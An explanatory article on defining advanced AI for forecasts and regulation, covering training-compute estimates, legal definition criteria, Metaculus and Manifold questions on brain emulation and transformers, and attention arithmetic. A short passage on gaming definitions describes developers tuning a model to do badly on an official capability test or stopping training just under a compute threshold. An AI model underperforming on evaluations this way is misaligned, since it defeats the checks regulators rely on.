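# Defining advanced AI by its architecture, its capabilities or its training compute in forecasts and rules

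## Three ways to define an advanced AI system

Forecasters and lawmakers often need to distinguish the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems from ordinary software. A forecasting site that asks when such a system will arrive has to state what would count as one. A parliament that wants to impose extra duties on the developers of such systems has to state which developers it means. An *architecture-based definition* identifies systems by how their makers built them. A *capability-based definition* identifies them by what they can do, however they were built. A *compute-based definition* identifies them by the amount or cost of the computation used to train them.

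A single system can be described in all three ways. One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By architecture, it is a transformer, a kind of neural network, with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which it uses only 49 billion on a given piece of text. By capability, at its maximum effort setting, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models of the time. By training compute, it is a model trained with roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

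As the technology changes, a system may fit one of these descriptions but not another. If DeepSeek had reached the same scores with a design other than the transformer, its model would fit the capability description but not the architectural one. A rival that reached those scores with a tenth of the computation would fall outside a definition based on the compute used to train DeepSeek's model. "Three to six months behind" goes out of date with any developer's next release, so a drafter who defines by capability has to choose between a fixed threshold, which the whole field may soon pass, and a moving one, which somebody has to keep measuring.

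### The vocabulary of architecture

Definitions based on architecture use several technical terms. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and training adjusts the numerical weights in these layers. In self-supervised learning, the network learns to predict a hidden part of raw data, often the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, underlies most large language models. It uses attention, an operation that lets the network weigh the other words in a passage while it processes each one. Brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a scan of its structure. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate how neurons signal and store information.

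These terms are less precise than they look. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* uses "neuromorphic AI" for systems that borrow some elements from biology without being fully biologically realistic. It lists among the brain's known principles that the brain is a neural network and that it learns by reinforcement, or from reward. DeepSeek's model is also a neural network, and its makers used reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. On a loose reading, the model is therefore neuromorphic, though people who contrasted brain-like machines with deep learning surely didn't mean to include it.

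### Counting training compute

For most language models, two numbers give a fair estimate of training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. When a transformer processes one token (a word or a fragment of a word), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass through the network costs 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter so as to reduce the error. That costs about twice as much, or 4 operations. The sum is 6 operations per parameter per token:

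C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 10^23 FLOP. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, it takes about 10^25. EU rules treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and they presume systemic risk above 10^25. Several American rules set a threshold of 10^26, which a model trained on the same data would reach with about a trillion parameters.

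Because the formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples for small models. One model has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second model is about six times the size of the first but took little more than half the compute.

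The formula needs an adjustment for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI models, and the method in its *Estimation* notes counts only the active parameters in such a model. That gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, about thirty times more and above every threshold just mentioned. The lower figure covers only the initial training run. DeepSeek then trained specialist versions of the model and merged their skills into one model. If that work added just over 3 per cent, the total passed 10^25.

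The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' arithmetic, the ratio of this computation to the rest is the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width. For a network 10,000 numbers wide that reads 8,000 tokens at a time, it adds about 7 per cent. At a million tokens, with ordinary attention, it would be eight times the rest. DeepSeek's engineers compressed the attention step to reduce this kind of computation, so a change of architecture can alter how accurate the standard compute estimate is.

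When parameter and token counts are unknown, another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI took 2,500 chip-days, a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed 30 per cent utilisation, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer has all of these numbers, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI gives its most speculative estimates, including GPT-4's, a 90 per cent range of 31 times in either direction, so an estimate of 10^25 FLOP would have a range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI infers the compute of some models from their benchmark scores, which makes those figures measurements of capability expressed as compute.

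Training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, is an easily measured proxy for what a rule is meant to address. The case for using it rests on results like those of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. On their fitted curve, ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Varying the network's proportions by a factor of 40 changed the error by only a few per cent. But they had trained the models they compared in much the same way. Epoch AI notes that benchmark performance is harder to predict from compute across models with different designs, data and training methods, though the two remain correlated. A threshold that stays in force for years has to be applied across models that differ in these ways.

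### What a forecaster needs and what a regulator needs

Forecasters need a clear answer to their question on a known date. One judge settles the question once by applying written resolution criteria, which can rely on evidence that appears only after the event. If the judge cannot tell whether the event has happened, nobody can score the forecasts.

A developer must know in advance whether a rule covers a planned model, because the duties may begin before release, and an authority must be able to check the developer's answer. The rule also applies repeatedly, to firms that may gain by falling outside it. The European Commission gave similar reasons for relying on compute. It wanted conditions that are "simple to check" and judged a precise list of qualifying capabilities unfeasible, though it called compute an "imperfect proxy".

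The legal scholar Jonas Schuett turned such needs into a checklist. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for legal definitions, mostly from EU and US law:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive, that is, catch cases that need no regulation given the rule's purpose. This follows from the principle of proportionality.
- It must not be under-inclusive, that is, miss cases the drafter meant to catch, or the rule will not be effective.
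- It must be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. Precision and understandability both come from the European principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine against vague statutes.
- It should be practicable: people should be able to apply it with little effort and with information they typically have.
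- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett grounds practicability and flexibility in good legislative practice, a weaker footing than the other four have.

Schuett argued that lawmakers should not use the word "AI" to set a rule's scope. Definitions of AI cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also miss dangerous failures. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, for example, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is not AI. Most definitions also explain "intelligence", a disputed word, with another disputed word. Schuett proposed that lawmakers instead start from the risk they want to reduce, then define the technique, use or capability that causes it. His ratings are below.

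| Does the definition meet the requirement? | The word "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Since each approach in the table has flaws, Schuett recommended combining elements. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Each added element narrows the scope, which reduces over-inclusion but can make under-inclusion worse.

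The high marks for capability are somewhat doubtful, because Schuett's examples are capabilities a system either has or lacks, such as the ability to handle physical objects or to make a decision with no human involved, while the capabilities at issue in advanced AI come in degrees. Schuett recognized this difficulty with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He doubted that anyone could define such generality precisely enough for law, and suggested that lawmakers define capabilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. He also advised against relying on technique alone for AGI, since experts disagreed about which technique would produce it. His categories do not include training compute. It is closest to technique, because it describes how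 a developer made the system, but drafters use it as a proxy for capability.

### Bostrom's definition by performance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence by capability alone. He described it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide. In *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998), Bostrom gave an earlier version of the definition and noted that it "leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented", whether as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

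In the 1998 paper, Bostrom looked mainly to methods modelled on the brain. He judged that backpropagation, the standard procedure behind the backward pass described above, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Deep learning has since used it to train networks with more than a trillion parameters. A definition based on the techniques that looked promising in 1998 could easily have missed today's systems, while the definition by performance still applies to them unchanged.

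A capability definition also has drawbacks. Bostrom still needed a clause about what kind of thing qualifies. Companies and the scientific community do not, although they do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and perform worse than a single brain in many fields. A judge also has no way to measure "greatly" or "virtually all". This vagueness does little harm in a book about what would follow if such a system existed, but in a forecasting question the judge would have to rely on personal opinion, and a developer could not plan around the definition.

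### Four tests for a definition

These needs lead to several tests for any definition of advanced AI. It must cover what its drafter meant to cover and little else, which combines Schuett's first two requirements. Somebody must be able to check whether a system meets it, using information that person will really have. The definition must also still work as technology changes. Bostrom's does well on this test, but a list of techniques may not.

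The remaining test, which Schuett's list does not include, is whether a developer can game the definition. Under a compute threshold of 10^25, a developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24. It can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. Under a capability-based rule, the developer can tune a model to do badly on the official test, or avoid running the test at all. Under an architecture-based rule, it can swap one component or just rename the old one. Forecasting questions suffer less from this, since few forecasters can influence the technology to change the outcome, but a loosely worded criterion can still lead to disputes about the result after the date has passed.

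## Forecasting whether brain emulation or deep learning comes first

Some forecasting questions are about the architecture itself. One is Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), number 372 on a site where the public assigns probabilities to future events. An older copy of its page, Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, has the full resolution criteria. The question resolves Yes if somebody creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" before any other form of human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome, the map of connections between neurons, with as much physical detail as proves necessary. A rival counts as human-level if it equals or surpasses people in "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". If neither exists by 1 January 2060, the question resolves as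 ambiguous and no forecast earns or loses points.

An edit in October 2018 introduced that last rule. Before then, the question would have resolved No if there was no human-level AI by 2060. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that none arrives by 2060 and a 5 per cent chance that emulation arrives first. Under the old rule, the right forecast is 5 per cent. The new rule excludes the cases where none arrives, so the forecast concerns only which comes first, and the right figure is 5 out of 50, or 10 per cent. In October 2025, with 434 forecasters, the forecast was 1.3 per cent.

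In June 2020 Matthew Barnett posed question 4055, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The median forecast was 95 per cent in both late 2024 and November 2025. The mean in late 2024 was only about 85 per cent, so a minority of forecasters must have given much lower numbers. Together, this median and the one for the emulation question leave a little under 4 per cent for a first AGI that is neither an emulation nor based on deep learning, though different people answered the two questions and may have had different thresholds for AGI in mind. Saved copies of question 4055 lack its resolution criteria, so it can be interpreted only from its title.

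### Why each question needs two definitions

Both questions combine a capability-based definition with an architecture-based one. The capability clause determines when to judge the question, and the architecture clause determines the answer. Without the capability clause, "first" would have no meaning, because deep-learning systems of some kind existed long before either question opened.

The capability clause in question 372 is loose. A judge who requires only "most" human capabilities could pick a date years earlier than one who requires "all". That gap would decide who was right in a question about the date of AGI, but in a question about which technology comes first, it matters only if the leading architecture changes between the two dates. Emulation is unlikely to take the lead in that time, because forecasters expect it so late. As of October 2025, the community estimate for Metaculus'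 *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The answer to question 372 is therefore probably No, whether the judge dates human-level AI to 2030 or 2040. The answer to question 4055 depends more on the judge's standard, because a stricter standard of AGI gives some new technique more time to displace deep learning.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

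People took brain emulation more seriously as a route to advanced AI when these arguments began. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" by capability, as a system able to do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents could select any number of research approaches that they thought might contribute most to such a system. Some of the results are below.

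| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| The study of human cognition | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that combine many functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

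Of the respondents from the AGI conferences, 46 per cent chose emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group was also the largest, and it supplied about two thirds of the votes for emulation.

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey. The experts did poorly, but not terribly, since the shares are not probabilities and someone who ticked both cognitive science and neural networks was not wrong about neural networks. Müller and Bostrom called the list an "eclectic mix" and used it partly to get respondents thinking before they gave dates. The design of the date questions has aged better because the survey's definition, like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, names no technique, so anyone can still check those forecasts against a language model.

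### Hanson's case for emulation

The economist Robin Hanson argued at length for emulation in *The Age of Em*, which the background to question 372 cites. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Alternatively, they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Emulating a brain requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. Hanson expected all of these within roughly a century.

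Hanson expected emulation to come first because he thought it would cost less. In a post announcing a bet on the outcome, he pointed to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have built up so many detailed adaptations that it makes little sense to redesign them. He argued that the human mind is among the most intricate systems of this kind and that the world economy has adapted to it, so a developer who could copy that detail would have a large advantage over one who had to reinvent it. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI by the usual methods would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Impressive new demonstrations did not change his mind, because he remembered old ones that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

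The extrapolation has proved poor, partly because of how Hanson divided the field. By the usual methods he meant "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". That describes large language models poorly, since they get their parameters by fitting text that people wrote. Developers thus found a way to capture much human detail without scanning a brain, an option missing from the choice between copying a mind and rewriting it by hand. The cost argument may even count in favour of language models, because they inherit from human writing much that a programmer would otherwise have to supply.

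Barnett also bet with Hanson on whether emulations would come before AGI built from scratch. In late 2024, forecasters answering Barnett's question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance.

### Brain emulation in 2026

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that combines them. Mapping has advanced fastest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The largest map to date covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*, September 2026). A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human's has 86 billion.

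A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of the neurons themselves, as Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Researchers have to fit those values to recordings from living animals, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, cover around half. David Dalrymple, who was working on simulating the worm at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, it was still open in 2025.

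Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but these are not emulations in any strong sense. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model from Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has.

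Schons thought a good emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva could arrive in three to eight years, and a first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He said the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, also put human emulation a few decades away, but one of its investigators co-wrote the report that Schons led, so this is hardly independent confirmation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that also relies on that report, was more pessimistic about what would arrive, because most work so far leaves out the slow changes in connections that underlie learning. An emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories, so it would fail the requirement in question 372 that an emulated human be "lasting".

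### Systems that fall between the categories

The forecasts treat emulation and deep learning as separate, but the first human-level system could combine them. Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction between simulation and emulation settles some cases. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. On this view the model is a simulation, and for question 372 it would be a rival to emulation.

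Networks that contain real wiring are harder to classify. After the release of the male fly map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find. In some, the programmer had trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring or run backpropagation through the wiring itself, and Mineault considered the connectome "beside the point" in these cases. A human-scale system built this way would contain a connectome but owe much of its ability to deep learning's training method, so judges could disagree about whether it counts as "direct simulation of the neural connectome".

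Partial emulations are also hard to classify. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The Fudan model meets that threshold even though its wiring is largely guesswork, while a faithful model of the cortex alone would not. They therefore also rate models on features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and whether connections can change. Partial models may well matter before whole ones do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that many of them would precede a whole emulation, and that AI developers would take over any that proved powerful. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so even the first whole "emulated human" could be a composite rather than a copy of one person.

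Deep learning is also hard to define precisely. *For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that superintelligence would not come from deep learning. As a rule of thumb, the post counts an architecture as deep learning if it has millions or more randomly initialised parameters, arranged in largely uniform layers and updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. Its weak thesis is that deep learning will not be sufficient for superintelligence, and its strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning as a component at all. Even a few neural-network layers that preprocess images for the system would refute the strong thesis, but using deep learning to help design the hardware would not.

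A superintelligent system could join a deep network to a symbolic reasoner, a program that manipulates explicit logical statements, where neither could reach superintelligence alone. Such a system would refute the strong thesis but fit the weak one. Whether it is "based on" deep learning, in the words of question 4055, depends on how much the judge thinks the network contributes. One commenter on the post said that his probability for the weak thesis depended "a ton" on how much else the system could contain. Another argued that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, because intelligence comes from adjusting large networks of connections. If a judge agreed, question 4055 would resolve Yes even for a brain emulation.

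Naming a narrower technique removes some of this doubt. The market *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used* concerns a single training method. Its rules allow variants that keep the essentials, such as a global error signal, and explicitly exclude others, including evolutionary strategies and predictive coding with local error signals. But the answer covers less, because a deep network trained by one of the excluded methods would count as No even though most people would still call it deep learning.

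In Hanson's own bet, he and Joshua Fox agreed to place the AGI of the day on a spectrum from an emulation of the cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort found in AI journals when they made the bet. They will classify the system by whichever end is nearer. The bet comes due when non-biological general intelligence controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, and the winner is whoever backed the kind that controls more of that power. Under these terms, one stray component or early prototype cannot decide the result. But "nearer" is still a matter of opinion, and the bet becomes void if its terms make little sense by then. A reader remarked that the arrangement depends on mutual good faith, which is easier for two acquaintances than for 434 strangers on a website.

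### When the architecture is what one wants to know

These difficulties are worth accepting when a decision depends on which architecture comes first. For example, someone deciding whether to fund emulation research needs to know whether emulations will exist in time to affect how other AI develops. The 2026 memo concluded that spending on emulation before AGI was probably not cost-effective, partly on the expectation that AGI would come first. A forecast of capabilities alone could not have supported that conclusion, because it would be the same whichever technology came first.

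A forecast for a particular architecture doesn't serve a person who wants to know when machines will be able to do most human work. If that person follows the forecast for brain emulation because emulation once seemed the most likely route, the date of 2073 will be badly misleading. Anyone who needs both answers can ask one question about when a capability will arrive, by any method, and another about which architecture will achieve it. A dispute over how to classify a hybrid then affects only the answer about architecture.

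## The wager on whether transformers still lead in 2027

Some forecasts concern a single deep learning design. The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet about the transformer. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" holds the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. Rush wins if transformers have lost that position. The quoted wording comes from *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the bet at Manifold, a website where people trade predictions with play money. Like the questions about emulation, the bet combines a capability condition (benchmark results) with an architectural one.

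Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, gave his reasons to Chris Potts of Stanford in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022). While preparing a talk on five years of transformers, he had concluded that nothing important about their core structure had changed since 2017. He was also interested in S4, a very different design that was doing well on some tasks, and he hoped that a small laboratory could still come up with something new. But he already expected to lose, because training a very large model takes years of planning, which discourages risky changes. He also thought chip makers would build transformers into their hardware, making alternatives even harder to explore. He called the wager as much about the sociology of science as about language processing, so a win for Frankle would not show that the transformer is the best possible design.

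Frankle, then at the AI company MosaicML, defended his side on the podcast Latent Space in May 2023. He argued that fundamental improvements in architecture are rare and that older designs had lasted for decades. His colleague Abhinav Venigalla replied that much of the bet "hinges on what counts as attention". The bet is still open with less than a month to go. Venigalla's point has become more important because the main rivals to the transformer now either contain attention or closely resemble it.

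### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. An attention layer multiplies that vector by three sets of learned weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to other tokens, and the value for the information it passes on. To process token number t, the layer then does the following:

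1. It compares the query q_t with the key k_i of every token so far, including token t itself. The score is the dot product: multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the results.
2. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It averages the values v_i, using those weights. The result is the layer's output for token t.

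Suppose three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values (3, 5), (2, 7) and (10, 0). A query of (10, 0) gives scores of 10, 0 and 6. Softmax gives the first token about 98 per cent of the weight, so the output is roughly (3.1, 4.9), very close to the first token's value. Attention has retrieved one item from the text almost exactly. (Real layers also scale the scores by a constant and run many such comparisons side by side.)

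Before 2017, attention was an addition to recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a running memory, called the state, from each token to the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, dropped the recurrent part. The new model translated better and trained much faster. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that transformers train faster because chips can work on the whole text at once, while a recurrent network must compute the state at one token before it can compute the next. The drawback is that attention compares all pairs of tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens requires about 50 million.

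### Linear attention is also a recurrent network

Linear attention avoids that cost by leaving out softmax and using the scores themselves as weights. The output for token t is then the sum of each earlier value v_i multiplied by its score, k_i · q_t. Since the query is the same in every term, it can be moved outside the sum:

(v_1 k_1^T + v_2 k_2^T + … + v_t k_t^T) q_t

Each v_i k_i^T is a table of numbers, formed by multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key. The layer can add these tables together as it reads and never has to look back at the old keys and values. If S_t is the running total, two short formulas describe the whole layer:

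S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T

output = S_t q_t

This is a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, S, which it updates with each new token and uses to produce an output. The sum over earlier tokens and the running total give exactly the same numbers, so whether the layer is "attention" or "recurrence" depends on which formula one writes down. Researchers noticed this early. A reading list in Latent Space's 2024 talk on alternatives to transformers includes a paper called *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks).

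Linear attention can save a lot of memory. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, so it holds more numbers than S after 64 tokens and reaches 25.6 million after 100,000. But a fixed-size state mixes the values it stores. In the example above, linear attention returns (90, 50), or about (5.6, 3.1) after division by the total score, instead of (3, 5), because the third token's value has mixed with the first's.

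State-space models, the family to which S4 belongs, come from a different tradition, but some of them fit the same formula with one addition. At each step, the old state fades by a factor a_t:

S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T

State-space researchers call v the input and write k and q as the matrices B and C, but the arithmetic is the same. If a_t is always 1, the model is ordinary linear attention, and values below 1 make older tokens count for less.

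S4 is further from attention. Its equivalents of k and q are the same for every token, so the weight on an earlier token depends on its distance and not its content. Later state-space models such as Mamba let these quantities vary with the text, as attention does. State-space models, which prompted Rush's bet, have thus become more like transformers, so a win for a later one would be harder to classify than a win for S4.

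### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (Ai2, 2026) compared Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Olmo Hybrid, which keeps a few attention layers and replaces the rest with recurrent ones. The models' data and training were closely matched, so most of the difference should come from the architecture. The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better, especially nouns, verbs and adjectives. Its lead almost vanished where the next token repeated an earlier passage word for word, since attention layers can look the passage up. In a test of smaller models, one with no attention layers fell behind on repeated tokens, which helps explain why designers keep some.

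The ratio of attention layers to recurrent layers varies between models. Jamba, released by the Israeli company AI21 Labs in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Two 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, have one ordinary attention layer for every three recurrent ones. Their recurrent layers use versions of linear attention that erase part of the old memory before writing to it. Moonshot calls its version Kimi Delta Attention, so by Moonshot's labels every layer in Kimi Linear is an attention layer.

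The bet's proposition doesn't settle whether a model that is three quarters recurrent counts as "Transformer-like". A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and being told that they count if the experts are transformers. That answer helps classify DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not Jamba, which another trader asked about. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle. He wasn't sure how to classify a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks.

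Other questions on Manifold have more explicit rules:

- *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the work of passing information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention.
- *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means state of the art) resolves No only if the leading model differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.
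- *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* states in advance that hybrids with transformer components do not count as a loss for transformers. Its background text lists cheaper variants of attention among the alternatives to transformers.

Applied to the same models, these rules give different answers.

| Would this model count as a transformer? | First AGI | State of the art by 2026 | Dominance before 2028 |
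|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next or Kimi Linear | Yes, if their recurrent layers count as linear attention | Probably | Yes |
| Jamba | Only if Mamba layers count as attention | Probably | Yes |
| Linear attention in every layer | Yes | Up to the judge | Probably not |
| State-space layers only | Depends on how one writes the formula | Up to the judge | No |

The first rule is hardest to apply to a model like Kimi Linear, because most of it is a transformer only if its recurrent layers are called attention. The third rule avoids that problem by requiring a judge to find only some transformer component, but this makes it very generous. A model with one attention layer in a hundred would still count in the transformer's favor, much as a single preprocessing network could decide a question about whether a system uses deep learning.

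### Forecasts of 98 and 64 per cent

In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which covers most language benchmarks on the same date as the bet, stood at 98 per cent. In April 2026, the Manifold market on the bet stood at 64 per cent. The gap is surprising because the two questions have nearly the same wording. The bet's term, "Transformer-like", is if anything broader than Metaculus' "transformer", so Manifold's figure should be higher.

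News about new models between the two dates is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the sites. The Manifold market was at 56 per cent in August 2025, so the sites already disagreed then, and Manifold's traders later became more confident in transformers.

Both numbers rest on little activity. Metaculus had only 19 forecasters. Its figure had been 72 per cent in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and 90 per cent in February 2025, with 16, so a few people may have moved it a lot. Manifold had 129 traders, but only three of them had joined since August, and total trading had grown from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. A price can stay wrong for a long time when few people are trading. Anyone certain of a Yes could have bought at 64 and made a 56 per cent profit in play money within nine months.

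Doubt about hybrids probably explains some of the rest. If Manifold's traders agreed with Metaculus that the leading models would almost certainly contain attention, a price of 64 per cent would imply about a one in three chance that a hybrid would lead and the judge would decide it wasn't a transformer. That seems too high, given how lenient Rush was about mixtures of experts, but a smaller doubt combined with thin trading could produce the price.

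Questions with a clearer or more generous rule tend to have higher forecasts. The Manifold question that requires a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers was at 97 per cent in December 2025. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which had 66 forecasters and a deadline of December 2025, was at 94 per cent. Traders on the question that protects hybrids gave transformers an 85 per cent chance of staying dominant until 2028. That is well above 64 per cent, even though the deadline is a year later and the scope includes computer vision and time series. But the question had only six traders, so it is weak evidence that the clause about hybrids raised the forecast.

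### Architectures that companies do not publish

A precise rule about layers is useful only if the judge can find out which layers a model uses. Anyone can inspect Olmo Hybrid, for example, because Ai2 publishes its weights. But the strongest models mostly come from companies that keep their weights private. Since one general-purpose model can lead on many language benchmarks at once, the bet could depend on the design of one or two private models.

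These companies do describe their models in broad terms. OpenAI called GPT-4 a transformer-style model in 2023 but withheld further details of its architecture, and Google described its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025 as mixture-of-experts transformers. Such descriptions may be enough for the bet, but they wouldn't be enough for the rule on the first AGI, because a company could replace three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones and still call the model a transformer.

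A judge also cannot assume that the designs have stayed the same. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* ("The father of the transformer leaves Google; Altman waited ten years for him"), a 2026 article in the Chinese outlet 字母榜. The article describes nearly all mainstream models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, as built on transformers, and presents Shazeer's move as part of the search for what comes next.

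Outsiders could look for signs of recurrence in a model's behaviour, such as an advantage on meaningful words that disappears on repeated text. But Ai2 could attribute that pattern to the architecture only because it had a transformer with nearly the same data and training, and could see the probability each model gave to every token. Li and Merrill (2026) ran the same comparison, also using matched checkpoints (saved copies) of the two Olmo models. For a closed model, only the developer is likely to have a matching transformer, so a judge would have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

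## Artificial general intelligence in forecasting questions, surveys and a contract

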